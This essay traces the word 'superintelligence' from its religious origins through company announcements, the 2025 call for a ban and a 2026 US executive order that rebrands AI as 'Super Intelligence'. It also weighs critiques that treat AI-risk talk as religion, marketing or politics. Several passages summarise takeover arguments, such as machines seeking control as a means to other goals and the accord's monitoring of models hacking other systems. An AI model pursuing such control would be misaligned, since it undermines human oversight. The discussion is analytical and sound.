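The word "superintelligence" was in use long before anyone applied it to computers. Brigitte Nerlich (2024), who studies science communication at the University of Nottingham, traces it in a blog post to 1822, when it referred to God. By about 1876 it could mean unusually great intelligence in general. She found that its use rose steeply in books from around 2014, the year of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and nearly vertically in the news from about 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google searches for the word jumped most in 2020, because of a comedy film called *Superintelligence*.

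Companies then adopted the word "superintelligence" for what they planned to build. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI explained in a note that it had chosen "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress "a much higher capability level", so it still used the word roughly as Bostrom had. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it.

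A month later Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It soon raised a billion dollars.

In September 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away. The phrase is less precise than it sounds, since two thousand days would end in March 2030 and five thousand in June 2038. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He also called AI's help with AI research a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement, and described a singularity that happens gradually as wonders become routine.

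Altman combines terms that earlier writers had kept apart. Vinge's event horizon was a point beyond which nobody could foresee the future, but Altman forecasts what AI will do in 2026 and 2027. His singularity also lacks the discontinuity that Eden found in every careful account, and resembles Kurzweil's long period of change more than Vinge's rupture. A reader who first met the word in this essay might reasonably think that "the singularity" means the continued improvement of ChatGPT.

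Mark Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. A month later he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and promised everyone a personal one, which would help them reach their goals and be better friends. Such a helper could meet Bostrom's definition, but it wouldn't need to exceed humans in virtually all domains to do these things. In November 2025 Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman announced a team for "humanist superintelligence" and said that its systems would tend to specialise in particular fields, such as medicine, although Bostrom's definition excludes specialised systems.

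### A call to prohibit it

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. The first signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" is a clearer standard than "humans", the word Bostrom used in 2014. Like Bostrom, the signatories leave consciousness out of the definition. They don't say how large a margin counts as "significantly" or who would measure it, and a law would have to specify both. But the ban clearly wouldn't apply to a medical system or a translation service, whatever its maker called it.

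The safety condition is harder to interpret. If the only way to show that a superintelligence is controllable is to build one, the prohibition would be permanent. The signatories could answer that researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems, and that the proposal is meant to keep the ban in place until somebody finds a convincing method.

The institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. The institute, which wants a ban, chose the questions, and "until it is proven safe" is easy to agree with. The result still suggests that people can form a view about superhuman machines without anyone mentioning robots or feelings.

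### Executive Order 14434

Within a year, the American government had given the same word a different meaning. On 19 September 2026, Donald Trump asked his followers on Truth Social to choose a new name for AI from "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence". "Superior" won, according to Key4biz's *Trump*, an Italian report. Three days later, at the United Nations, he announced "Super Intelligence", which had not been an option.

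According to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, he told the General Assembly that "the use of the word 'artificial' makes intelligence fake." Goode had noticed a similar complaint among believers in the singularity, who thought "artificial" was an outdated label for machines that would soon design themselves.

Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that aren't statutes. They don't have to change old regulations or contracts. The order changes no law, imposes no duties on private companies and contains no penalties.

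For now, "Super Intelligence" means what "artificial intelligence" means in an existing statute. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* gives the statutory definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A spam filter meets this definition because it predicts which messages are unwanted and decides where to put them.

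| Source | What counts | Does a chess program count? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | An intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest | No |
| The 2025 statement | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| Order 14434, 2026 | A machine-based system that predicts, recommends or decides | Yes |

The order removes the comparison with humans that was central to Bostrom's definition. Under the government's definition, Super Intelligence has existed since computers began playing chess in the 1950s. Read with this meaning, the 2025 statement would appear to demand a ban on software as ordinary as spam filters. The two terms sound the same and differ in writing only by capital letters and a space. The Federal Trade Commission has already failed to keep them distinct, writing "superintelligence" as one word in a press release,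 according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026).

None of the three definitions mentions consciousness. The statute, like Bostrom, defines intelligence by what a system does. The order therefore keeps the capability view but drops the requirement that the capability be superhuman.

### Defenders and critics

The order justifies the new term on the grounds that it "more appropriately captures the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities of these technologies". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes this passage, along with Trump's claim that the technology is far bigger than the internet. In a White House fact sheet, which 1news.az's *Белый дом* gives in Russian, the administration argues that today's systems open up new forms of human creativity, whereas "artificial intelligence" suggests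 that they merely imitate or automate the human mind.

This argument has some merit. Today's best systems can do far more than those built by the researchers who named the field in the 1950s, and the name "artificial intelligence" doesn't reflect that. But the new name covers the weakest systems as well as the best, so it is no better at showing what a particular system can do. The argument about human creativity also fits Vinge's intelligence amplification better than Bostrom's "superintelligence", which mostly described machines that would no longer need people.

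Simon Coghlan, a lecturer in digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, said the term "exaggerates the current capacities of AI" and doubted it would last. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called it "just marketing", since developers would be happy to see their products called super. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for Defense One, objected that Trump was rebranding AI with an existing term of art.

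Others objected to the government choosing people's words for them. On 8 October Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*, Billy Binion, a reporter for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, compared this to the language policing that conservatives criticise in progressives. Elon Musk and Marc Benioff of Salesforce supported the change of term, and Key4biz reports that SpaceXAI changed its name to SpaceXSI.

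Officials have adopted the term unevenly. Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies for "SI-powered" surveillance of detention facilities, and the National Institutes of Health put up banners warning visitors that they might see both names. A day after the order, the Pentagon announced a project using the old term. During a nationwide halt to flights in November, a reporter asked the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be responsible. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," he replied, then said he couldn't rule anything out. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, thought Mullin almost seemed to be joking.

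On 28 November Trump criticised the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream for saying "artificial intelligence", and said the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would soon make his term, "super intelligence", mandatory. The SEC regulates listed companies, not broadcasters' speech. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that the SEC could issue guidance or question companies about their filings, but that a binding rule would probably need a formal process and could violate the First Amendment. William Birdthistle, a former SEC division director, saw no credible legal way to mandate the term. On air, Bream acknowledged both names and said "the questions are still the same".

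### The accord and the missing definition

On the day he signed the order, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and has four layers:

- Controls inside each company monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work.
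- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Despite its title, the accord covers only some of what the order calls Super Intelligence. It calls for these measures from every company "training and deploying frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones. A board committee would be excessive for a spam filter, so the accord needed a separate term for powerful systems. Arnold & Porter note that the promises may matter even without a law behind them. A listed company that broke its public commitments could face action for misleading investors, and courts may come to treat the four layers as normal practice.

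In October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force will deal with consumers, religious organisations and companies, among others, and that Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax". Trump therefore uses "Super Intelligence" without the alarm that "superintelligence" had for Bostrom's readers.

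A proper definition may still come, because the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose one for Congress and to say whether it should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November. Two days later, IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'* described the order as keeping the existing definition and mentioned no new one. On 3 December the SEC published its chief accountant's statement on the "Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting", but Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) doesn't mention a new definition either. The proposal has apparently not been published, but Kratsios may have delivered it on time, since the order doesn't require him or the president to make it public.

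Only Congress can change the statute. A definition with a high threshold would bring the government's term closer to Bostrom's, but agencies would then need another name for most of what they now call SI. A broad definition would leave the law much as it is, and chess programs and spam filters would still legally count as SI.

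## The debate as religion, marketing or politics

Many critics of the superintelligence debate think that the idea is religious, that it distracts people from harm AI is already doing, or that AI companies use it to gain money and influence. These critics don't dispute any particular step in Good's or Bostrom's argument, and all of their criticisms could be true even if superintelligence were coming next year. It therefore matters whether a criticism gives a reason to doubt what machines will be able to do, or only a reason to distrust the people talking about it.

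### The rapture of the nerds

Some Christians expect a "rapture", when God will take believers up to heaven. In Ken MacLeod's 1998 science fiction novel *The Cassini Division*, a character calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", and several versions of the joke have circulated since. *Singularity Watch* (2008), a post in *First Things*, a magazine about religion and public life, took the version "the Rapture for geeks" from the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*.

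Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies at Manhattan College, made a serious argument for the comparison. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and the belief that people will receive purified bodies to live in it. It finds the same features in popular science books, above all those of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. Geraci expanded the article into a book two years later. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) describes the parallels in more detail.

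| | Ancient apocalyptic writers | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the world | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies make people learn slowly, forget and die |
| What will put it right | God, soon and according to plan | Technological evolution, soon and inevitably |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | A virtual world of superintelligent machines |
| How people will live in it | In glorified, angelic bodies | As uploaded minds |
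| What happens to the dead | God resurrects them | Machines simulate them so precisely that the copy is as good as the original |

Kurzweil has done little to hide his work's resemblance to religion. He has called it a "spiritual quest". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that he answered "Not yet" when asked in a documentary about his life whether God exists.

Geraci uses Japan to show that people can imagine intelligent machines differently. In Shinto, a Japanese religious tradition, manmade objects can be sacred, and Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for industrial robots when factories first installed them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. None of these accounts requires people to leave their bodies behind. This supports Geraci's claim that a society's religions influence its hopes for technology, but it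 doesn't help predict what the technology will do.

The table fits Kurzweil much better than Bostrom, whose argument about goals doesn't depend on uploading or a fixed date. Geraci's criticism therefore applies mostly to the singularity ideas that Bostrom and MIRI dropped from their public arguments in the 2010s.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, tries to show that the warnings about AI also follow the pattern of apocalyptic stories. Thelot divides these stories into six stages and matches each to AI: a corrupt world (flawed human bodies), a prophecy (technology will free people from their bodies), a time of suffering (workers lose their jobs), a threat to humanity's survival (a misaligned machine), a rescue (a brilliant researcher solves the problem) and a utopia (an age of abundance). Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient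 anxieties".

But few people believe this whole story. Kurzweil promises that people will leave the body and Yudkowsky warns of extinction, and the two disagree about what is likely to happen. The pattern is also so general that true warnings can fit it. Thelot's own example of a non-religious rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. If astronomers saw an asteroid heading for Earth, their warning's resemblance to the Book of Revelation would be a poor reason to ignore it.

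The usual reply to arguments of this kind is that the origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, and benzene does have a ring structure. In 2010 Geraci could accept this, since he thought the religious ideas mattered "whether or not they are plausible". By 2018 he had gone further, writing in *Engineering Prophecies* that the parallels "call into question the likelihood" of transcendent machines, because no apocalyptic vision has ever come true.

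This argument relies on a track record, so the reply about origins doesn't answer it. Thelot similarly cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events. The record shows that people are prone to false alarms. But no such list could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Most of the predictions also come from religious traditions, whereas Geraci grants that people can measure technical progress.

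A closer precedent is the historian Henry Adams. According to Fisher and Severini, he derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Like Kurzweil, he extrapolated from a measured trend, but his prediction was wrong. His failure is a good reason to distrust long extrapolations, but Good's argument doesn't start from a historical curve.

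### Faith and evidence

Two essays in Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* ask whether people accept the singularity on faith. In one, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello call believers "fideists", people whose belief rests on faith instead of reason or evidence. They compare the singularity to a miracle because both are momentous events that nobody can observe now. They find neither a sound proof nor good empirical evidence that the singularity will happen, but they don't conclude that it won't.

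Unlike the comparison with Revelation, this objection bears on what machines will be able to do. It points to a lack of evidence, so it would be just as strong without any mention of religion. It works better against someone who calls the singularity inevitable than against someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster, because a claim of inevitability needs much stronger evidence. More evidence exists now than in 2013, including measurements of how much AI contributes to AI research, but nobody has shown that an intelligence explosion must follow.

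In the other essay, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot writes about "technological supernaturalism", the belief that future machines will bring people back to life as software. She draws on terror management theory, which describes how people cope with knowing they will die. The theory could explain why uploading attracts people, but it is less clear why a fear of death would lead someone to expect machines to kill everyone. Proudfoot adds that none of this falsifies the singularity hypothesis, any more than it falsifies religion. In a printed reply, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen agrees that the technological and religious hopes are almost entirely parallel, but calls her distinctions about personal identity "analytic nitpicking".

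### Possible but implausible

The philosopher Luciano Floridi also used religious language, but his main objection was that superintelligence is implausible. In a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he divided people into two rival churches. His "Singularitarians" believe that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may come to dominate humanity, and that people living now have a duty to prevent this. His "AItheists" believe that real machine intelligence is impossible. Floridi thought both groups were wrong and distracted attention from how people were using the technology they already had.

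*Unknown Future, Repeated Present* (Simeone, 2022) compares Floridi's writing with Bostrom's. Floridi challenges the capability claims directly. He calls superintelligence "a mere logical possibility" and objects to the intelligence explosion because "a growth curve can easily be sigmoid", meaning that it rises steeply and then levels off. He is right that growth may level off, but it could do so far above the human level, and the machine would still be superintelligent.

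Bostrom replies that refusing to give probabilities hides the uncertainty without removing it. A government that ignores superintelligence is acting as if its probability were low, even if nobody has estimated it. But making an estimate doesn't make the number reliable, which is why Floridi wants people to spend their time on problems they understand better.

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, gave a humorous talk in Zagreb in October 2016 called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He used examples to attack the premises of the argument for fearing superintelligence. Einstein was far more intelligent than a cat, he said, but would have had trouble getting an unwilling one into a carrier. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat emus that were damaging crops. Cegłowski also cited a brilliant roommate who preferred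 to lie around doing nothing, as a reason to doubt that a very intelligent machine would necessarily try to improve itself.

The examples show that intelligence doesn't guarantee victory in every encounter. They are less reassuring over the long term, since humans generally decide where pet cats live and whether they breed. The lazy roommate is a better objection to the claim that every intelligent system will improve itself. Omohundro would reply that a system has a reason to improve itself if doing so would help it achieve a goal, and the roommate may not have had such a goal.

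Cegłowski also defended what he called outside arguments. If people in robes at a remote compound offer a clever case for joining them, a visitor can sensibly leave without finding the flaw in it. He saw similar warning signs in the grandiosity and strange behaviour of people who believed in superintelligence. This is a reasonable rule for someone who can't check an argument, but it depends on who is making it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement on extinction in 2023, so the rule now gives less clear grounds for dismissing the danger.

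Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets*, an opinion essay from 2020, shows how quickly such appeals to authority can become outdated. It names Bengio and Yann LeCun as leading researchers who considered the danger minimal. LeCun still does, but Bengio has become one of the best-known people warning about it. The essay also compares the argument for worrying to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. The comparison fits Bostrom's calculation about future lives, but it applies much less to someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 5 or 10 per cent, because people buy insurance against much less likely events.

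Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey of AI speculation by an artist and researcher in Belgrade, challenges Bostrom's argument more directly. Grba sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would define domination for itself and make it its ultimate purpose. Bostrom doesn't claim that it would, since he expects a machine to seek control as a means to some other end. Grba also complains that Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would emerge, but Bostrom has a chapter on possible routes, which include copying brains in software and selecting embryos for intelligence. Current Affairs criticises him for that chapter. It would have been fairer for Grba to complain that nobody has shown that any of the routes leads to superintelligence.

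Grba makes a more useful objection, that Russell and Tegmark write as if human interests were compatible enough for engineers to align a machine with all of them. But an employer and a striking worker may want opposite things. Even engineers who could give a machine exactly the goals they wanted would still have to choose whose goals to give it, and they have no special qualification to make that choice. These conflicts don't, however, make a powerful machine with bad goals any safer.

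Bostrom and Russell treated the separation of capability from consciousness as basic, but some academics link the two, a kind of speculation that Bostrom tried to avoid. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that a considerable proportion linked losing control of AI to its becoming conscious, sentient or autonomous, or acquiring moral feelings. One paper defines intelligent machines as sentient, and another expects AI to develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. The review left out books and blogs, where much of the debate takes place, so the proportion may be different there.

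### Testing the distraction claim

Floridi wrote in 2020 that people who call AI humanity's greatest existential risk write "as if most of humanity did not live in misery and suffering". Others argue that newspapers, researchers and politicians have limited time, so attention to extinction leaves less for other problems with AI, such as biased software and automated surveillance. This trade-off is plausible, but researchers can test whether it occurs.

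In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose the analysis after seeing the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society, such as discrimination, or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how worried they were about different risks.

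Participants worried much more about the immediate risks than about extinction, whichever headlines they read. The catastrophe headlines made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. Coverage in *The New York Times* is consistent with this, since both kinds of fear grew there together.

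The experiments tested opinions after people had read some headlines, and people can be concerned about many things at once. The results can't show what happens when resources are limited, such as when a foundation chooses between two grant applications or a parliament has time for only one bill. Bareis and colleagues report that critics also worry about this kind of competition, for research, money and regulators' attention.

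O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, offers some evidence about policy in his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models, that Britain set up a task force on extreme risks, and that even the European Union's AI Act has a section on the risks of general-purpose models.

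These examples support him only partly. He acknowledges that the American order also covered civil rights, competition and labour, and that the European law is also meant to regulate present harms. One section on future risks doesn't show that legislators would otherwise have written stronger rules about hiring software. Trump had also revoked Biden's order in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared. To show that governments are being distracted, someone would have to find protections that officials dropped or delayed because they were busy with superintelligence.

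### Who benefits

O'Sullivan argues more broadly that talk of superintelligence serves the powerful. He writes that the loudest warnings come from people building the systems they warn about. Executives such as Sam Altman present themselves as reluctant but indispensable guardians by describing AI as both inevitable and potentially fatal. The same story helps them raise money, because ordinary measures of a business seem irrelevant to a company making humanity's last invention. It also gives them a reason to hurry, since a less careful rival might build superintelligence first.

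O'Sullivan's best example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board, which was supposed to put the mission before profit, dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and most of the board members who had removed him left. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set aside the rhetoric about saving humanity when it conflicts with money and control. The episode shows that a board's promises are weak when staff and investors oppose it. It doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, and someone who believes in the danger should find the episode especially worrying.

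O'Sullivan accepts that his case doesn't depend on whether superintelligence arrives, because he is arguing about who gets to decide what companies build. His proposals, such as citizens' assemblies and giving workers a say in the software that manages them, would make sense either way. But he also claims that people have been promising human-level AI in "a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century, while the date keeps slipping. That has been true of some forecasters. In AI Impacts' surveys, however, the date by which machines would probably do every task better than people moved from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away in 2024, whereas a date that was merely slipping would have stayed the same distance away.

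The charge that these warnings are marketing has a similar limit. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful also promotes its capabilities, which may please investors. Readers therefore have good reason to discount what companies report about their own models and to look for independent tests. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave these warnings long before companies were selling chatbots, and Hinton left Google the same month he signed the statement on extinction.

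People who suspect the companies' motives disagree about what they are. O'Sullivan thinks that the warnings help companies escape democratic control. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that some chief executives want regulation to protect a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" from start-ups and open-source competitors. Both could be right about different companies or different laws. But if critics can infer both a wish for regulation and a wish to avoid it from the same warnings, we can't learn much from either motive about whether the warnings are true.

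The best-known ideological criticism is *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In this list, cosmism is a modern movement that hopes to spread intelligence through the universe, and Rationalism is the community around LessWrong. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and a vision of utopia through AGI, and that they descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They think the eugenicists' contempt for people considered less intelligent persists in these movements, and that AI companies use words like "safety" to avoid answering for the harm they do.

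The history of the Extropian mailing list and MIRI shows a real overlap in people and money, but the seven movements disagree with one another, and many people who worry about superintelligence belong to none of them. Current Affairs quotes Bostrom's view that there are "no compelling reasons to resist" using genetics to select the best children. He was writing about parents' choices, not forced sterilisations like those of the past, but critics think ranking lives by intelligence is still dangerous when parents do the choosing. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the history, people with better values could still design a machine with a badly chosen goal.

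Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument about the machines themselves. Engineers can test a system built for a particular job against the conditions of that job. Nobody can write an equivalent test for a system that is supposed to do anything, so Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Developers can reply that they test general models on many specific tasks. These tests catch some failures but can't cover every use. Gebru and Torres are close to Bostrom on this point, since he also thinks that a machine's good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

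Belief in superintelligence can have political effects whether or not it is true. Fisher and Severini argue that people who think AGI is coming and will transform society have a strong reason to build it first. Vinge had already predicted in 1993 that the desire for competitive advantage would drive people towards the singularity. If enough companies act on the belief, their spending may bring AGI closer. But critics who call AGI a self-fulfilling prophecy risk contradicting themselves if they also call it a fantasy, because no amount of spending can produce a machine that is impossible to build.

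Fear can also justify surveillance. Current Affairs describes a 2018 paper in which Bostrom imagined a "high-tech panopticon", where everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a name he said was ironic) with cameras and microphones, and software alerts monitoring stations to suspicious behaviour. He estimated that it would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. The paper concerns any technology that might let a few people devastate civilisation, not just AI. Even so, a government that took the danger seriously enough could use it to defend almost any intrusion. That is a reason to limit such governments, and it would be a stronger one if the danger were real, because more people would be willing to give up their freedom.

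### Scepticism as a political tool

Scepticism about superintelligence may also serve commercial interests. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum compared the subject with tobacco, industrial chemicals and global warming, where companies had paid for or promoted doubt about evidence that threatened their profits. He thought AI companies might do the same to avoid regulation. They would probably find it easier than the tobacco companies did, because the uncertainty about superintelligence is real and plenty of honest experts already doubt the danger, so a company would only have to publicise their views.

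Baum judged that most scepticism at the time was honest, though some might already have been political. His argument applies more naturally to people who would lose money from regulation. Andreessen, who accuses worried executives of acting in their own interest, invests in AI companies himself. Baum's argument is no reason to dismiss Floridi or Gebru, who criticise large technology companies and want them held more accountable.
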